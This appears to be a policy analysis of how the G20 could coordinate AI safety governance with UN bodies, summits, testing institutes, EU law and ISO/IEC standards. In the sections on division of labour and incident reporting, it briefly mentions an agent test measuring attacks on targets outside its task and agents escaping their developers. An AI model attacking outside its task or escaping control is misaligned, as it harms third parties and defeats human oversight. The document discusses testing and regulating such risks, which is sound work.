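In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus. But when the Assembly moved to appoint the panel's 40 members, the United States insisted on a vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American delegate, who called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

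The panel presented its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises its findings that the length of software task AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. This makes the panel easier to combine with the G20, since it isn't promoting a text of its own.

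The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. They had little common ground, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The European Union and Australia wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while the statements from Japan, Turkey and the Group of 77 developing countries and China didn't mention human rights. Access to the technology came up most often. In the written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group to put help with building their own capacity first, and most other groups put safety first. Burnham should therefore expect many governments to ask what they would get in return for a safety agreement.

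The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, the second day of the Miami summit, and the Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only that one further session, while the panel's members serve until February 2029.

G20 members split at the UN in November over a Russian-drafted resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. A General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan objected, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian news agency TASS reported that Brazil, China and India voted in favour. Most of these governments had accepted both bodies a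 year earlier, so the dispute was probably as much about Russia's authorship and the procedure as about AI. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

### The G7, the summits and the testing institutes

The G7's Hiroshima process has a working questionnaire, which the UN lacks. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers about how they identify and manage risks, but it doesn't check them against the companies' internal records. The G7 updated the questionnaire in May 2026, but its leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at Évian the next month.

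G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Such a scheme could help or hinder a G20 agreement, depending on how countries qualify. If any country that met a published safety standard could qualify, early access to advanced models would reward countries for meeting it. If the G7 simply chose its friends, China and many others would have no reason to meet the standard.

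The AI summits have gained supporters as they have moved away from frontier risks. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to work together on the dangers of frontier AI. In Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration on seven subjects, including skills, energy efficiency and economic growth. On security, they recognised "industry-led voluntary measures", as quoted in Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

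The summits' most durable results have been the organisations that grew out of them. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, and governments agreed at the Seoul summit in 2024 to connect their new testing institutes. The resulting network had ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. All except Kenya and Singapore belong to the G20. The network can compare methods and run joint tests, but it can't require a developer to hand over a model.

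### Two kinds of European law, and an organisation in Shanghai

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. It binds the states that ratify it, including any from outside Europe. But it leaves out national defence and most research on systems that are not yet in use, so it would usually not cover an AI model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory. Britain signed the treaty but had not ratified it by June 2026, when a minister told the House of Lords that it was flexible and gave states "broad discretion" over how to carry it out. With these exclusions and this discretion, the treaty can require less than a voluntary code, even though it is binding.

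The European Union's AI Act requires much more. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The fine for breaking these rules can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 explains how to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

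That chapter may be the closest thing to a finished standard for frontier developers. The Trump administration is very unlikely to endorse a European regulation, but negotiators could borrow the requirements that American companies already accept and omit any reference to the EU.

Premier Li Qiang proposed China's organisation in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which with China makes at least four G20 members. The agreement commits the organisation to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", which is no more precise than the G20's 2019 principles. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. These might attract more governments than a safety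 standard would, given what governments asked for in Geneva.

### How a standard gains legal weight

A voluntary technical standard can acquire legal force through trade law. Under the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that sets compulsory rules for products must use the relevant international standard as a basis for them if one exists or is nearly finished. It may depart from the standard if the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. If a rule pursues such an aim and follows the standard, a WTO panel will presume that it isn't an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless the complaining country proves otherwise.

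A dispute about sardines shows how this works. The European Union let sellers use the word "sardines" for only one species, which kept the name off tins of a related fish from Peru. An international food standard allowed that fish to be sold under names such as "Peruvian sardines". Peru complained to the WTO and won in 2002, because the standard would have protected European shoppers from confusion as well as the EU rule did.

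If Brazil wrote its own safety test for the AI in imported machines after ISO/IEC had published one, the United States could complain, but it would have to show that the ISO/IEC test was good enough for Brazil's purpose. The threat of such complaints would discourage governments from writing twenty different tests, but a weak international standard would give the United States an argument against a stricter country. Brazil could reply that it may choose its own level of safety and that the standard doesn't achieve that level, but it would have to be ready to defend this in a dispute. Governments that care about safety therefore have good reason to take part in writing the standard.

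The agreement would help less with frontier models than with machines. It covers goods, while a model that customers use over the internet is more like a service, for which the WTO's rules on standards are weaker. It also exempts what governments buy for their own use, and has little bearing on a model that its developer never releases. Enforcement is also patchy, because a government that loses a dispute can often stall by appealing. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked appointments.

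National and European law may matter more in practice. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, the developer can rely on the code of practice. European standards bodies can adopt an ISO/IEC text as their own, so work that begins with the G20 could eventually affect how the EU judges a developer.

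### Could a G20 text count as an international standard?

A G20 text would almost certainly not qualify under the WTO agreement. In 2012, the Appellate Body rejected Mexico's argument that the United States should have based its "dolphin-safe" tuna label on a definition from an agreement among countries that fish in the eastern Pacific. New countries could join that agreement only if the existing members invited them by consensus, so the body behind the definition wasn't open to every WTO member. The G20 is at least as closed, and the evaluation network would probably fail the same test.

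The G20 would therefore need a recognised standards body to adopt the details. Ministers supported standards adopted this way in the Carolina Principles. ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI that includes American and Chinese experts. Britain's national standards body, for example, could propose a standard on how developers record and report AI incidents. Experts would draft it, and national bodies would vote on it. It would pass if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members voted in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes were against. Unlike at a G20 summit, a single country could not block it.

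ISO usually takes about three years to produce a standard, so one proposed at the Manchester summit would be ready around the end of 2030. A national body can submit a finished standard for a fast-track vote, which could save a year or two if the text is uncontroversial. But AI standards may soon become controversial. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, said in July that consensus had become much more difficult in a more fragmented world (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

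The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is another possible route. In July it launched a group on identity and trust for AI agents with the backing of 54 governments, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The G20 should name one body for each subject. Otherwise, governments that lose an argument in ISO/IEC could reopen it at the ITU.

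### A division of labour, tried on one test

The simplest arrangement would give each effort the job it does best. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report would assess the science, and the evaluation network would develop test methods. G20 leaders would commit their governments to using those methods. Standards bodies would write the lasting technical details, and governments would enforce the result through national law.

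In September, AISI ran a test that measured how often an agent attacked targets outside its task. For a test like this, the scientists would judge whether behaviour in a simulation predicts behaviour in real systems. The network would decide how realistic the simulation must be, how many runs are needed and how much computing power the agent gets. At Manchester, the leaders would promise to require the test from developers in their countries. ISO/IEC would define the terms and the records a tester must keep, and each government would decide what happens to a developer that refuses.

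The first difficulty would be getting the United States to accept the science. It opposed the UN panel, so it might block a G20 text that relied on the panel's findings. Negotiators could cite the evidence without naming the panel, though this would somewhat weaken the panel's standing.

At the next step, China could reasonably object to having to impose a test that its scientists hadn't helped write. Inviting Chinese testers to work on this one method would be easier than admitting China to the whole network, because members could keep their more sensitive results to themselves.

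Standards bodies are also slow. An agent test that ISO/IEC began developing in 2027 would be badly out of date by 2030, so ISO/IEC should standardise what changes slowly, such as vocabulary, record-keeping and the qualifications of testers. The network could replace the test every few months. A national law could then refer to the current version, though some legislatures will dislike giving foreign scientists influence over domestic rules.

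Enforcement would remain uneven, because coordination among international bodies cannot make up for a missing national law. The European Union could use the AI Act, and California has a law for large developers, but the American federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements.

### Where the work would overlap

The G20 has no need for its own scientific assessment of AI, because the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel already overlap. The report examines advanced AI in detail, while the panel covers everything from child safety to culture and draws its members from every region. Two separate groups that reach the same conclusion can be more convincing than one, but less so in this case because Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

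The field of test methods is more crowded. Besides the evaluation network, the ITU works on benchmarks, the Delhi declaration called for a shared collection of tools, and the countries that signed the Paris Call promised a common framework of their own. Tanner and colleagues report that in July a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool tests and expertise from around the world. Competition between methods can expose weak ones, but a developer can't run every test before every release. The G20 could agree on a short list of tests that all members accept, whoever designed them.

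Duplication would do the most harm in incident reporting. EU law requires incident reporting, American agencies have published their own definitions of an incident, and the United States and China are setting up a channel for warnings. Burnham's proposal would add another route. A company whose agents have just escaped should not have to work out which of five definitions applies. The G20 could start from the common framework for AI incident reports that the OECD published in 2025, just as it took its AI principles from the OECD in 2019. China, India and Russia accepted the OECD's wording then, though they may be warier of it now.

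### Rival regimes or empty institutions?

In *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance* (2025), Chris Alden and Kenddrick Chan of LSE IDEAS, the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, warn of two risks. The first is fragmentation, in which a regime around the G7 and another led by China divide the world's standards between them. The second is hollowness, in which new bodies have too little money or support to change anything.

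They think the G20 can help with both because it is the only place where the competing blocs meet. That claim, written for a volume published to accompany a G20 summit, is too generous, since the same governments also meet in the UN Dialogue and in ISO/IEC. The G20 does have the advantage of being small, and its members include both the main developers and the largest markets.

International efforts show some signs of fragmentation. China has its new organisation, and the United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI. But many countries are avoiding a choice. Kazakhstan joined both groups in the summer of 2026 and then signed the Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier AI. Brazil helped found the Chinese organisation a month after attending the G7 summit as a guest. Governments in both camps have good reason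 to want standards that work in both.

The more immediate danger seems to be that existing efforts will exist in name but do little. The Dialogue has only one more guaranteed session, and G7 leaders left their own reporting process out of their texts. EconoTimes reported that Zambia abstained in the November vote because no money had been secured for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. A new body could also weaken existing ones by taking time from the same small group of officials and scientists who understand frontier AI.

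The Manchester summit could reduce this risk by funding work that already has staff. For example, G20 members could pay for scientists from poorer countries to spend a year with the evaluation network. SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder* recommends programmes of work that last several years, including one on digital governance, to protect them from political changes between presidencies. Such a programme would need an approved budget that extends beyond the UK's year as president.

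### The countries outside the room

Critics call small forums "club governance" because a few governments make rules that affect everyone. In making its case for the Dialogue, the UN said that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in its rules (IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

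The G20 is fairly criticized as exclusive, although it represents more countries than its name suggests. Through the European Union and the African Union, it covers 96 of the UN's 193 members. The other 97 have no representation, including Pakistan, Bangladesh and Vietnam, which together have more than 500 million people. The African Union also has only one seat, through which it represents 55 countries.

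One reply is that the G20 would mainly be restraining its own members. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel. If they make their developers test models more carefully, Bangladesh benefits without giving anything up. This is a good argument for rules on how developers behave, but a poor one for market restrictions, which could reduce outsiders' trade. It also assumes that the tests cover the dangers outsiders face. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Bengali, and a group with no Bengali speakers might never check.

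Another reply is that the universal alternative, the UN, doesn't work. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July that agreement among all 193 members was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker reports. But G20 members cause much of the difficulty. In September, Trump told the Assembly that his government would not accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A government can't fairly obstruct the UN and then use that obstruction as a reason to meet elsewhere.

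Giving outsiders a part in the work would be better. Britain could present its proposals at the second UN Dialogue, invite written comments and publish its answers. The Dialogue takes place six months before the Manchester summit, early enough to change a draft. Outsiders would have no veto, but they could point out missing languages or costs the G20 had overlooked. Passing the technical details through ISO/IEC or the ITU would then give many outsiders a vote.

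Poorer countries do take up such chances. At a June meeting of the ITU group that writes security standards, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that borrow from the World Bank, according to Biometric Update. But a delegation of one can't follow several drafting groups at once, which limits its influence, so travel money and technical training would matter as much as the invitation.

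Singapore has suggested a route from small agreements to a universal one. In September, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards that would start with comparable test methods and incident reports across borders. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting it. The G20 is also most likely to agree on test methods and incident reports, so a text from Manchester could serve as a first draft for the convention. Countries outside the G20 would then negotiate over it as equals, and might well insist on adding access to technology, which many of them asked for in Geneva.
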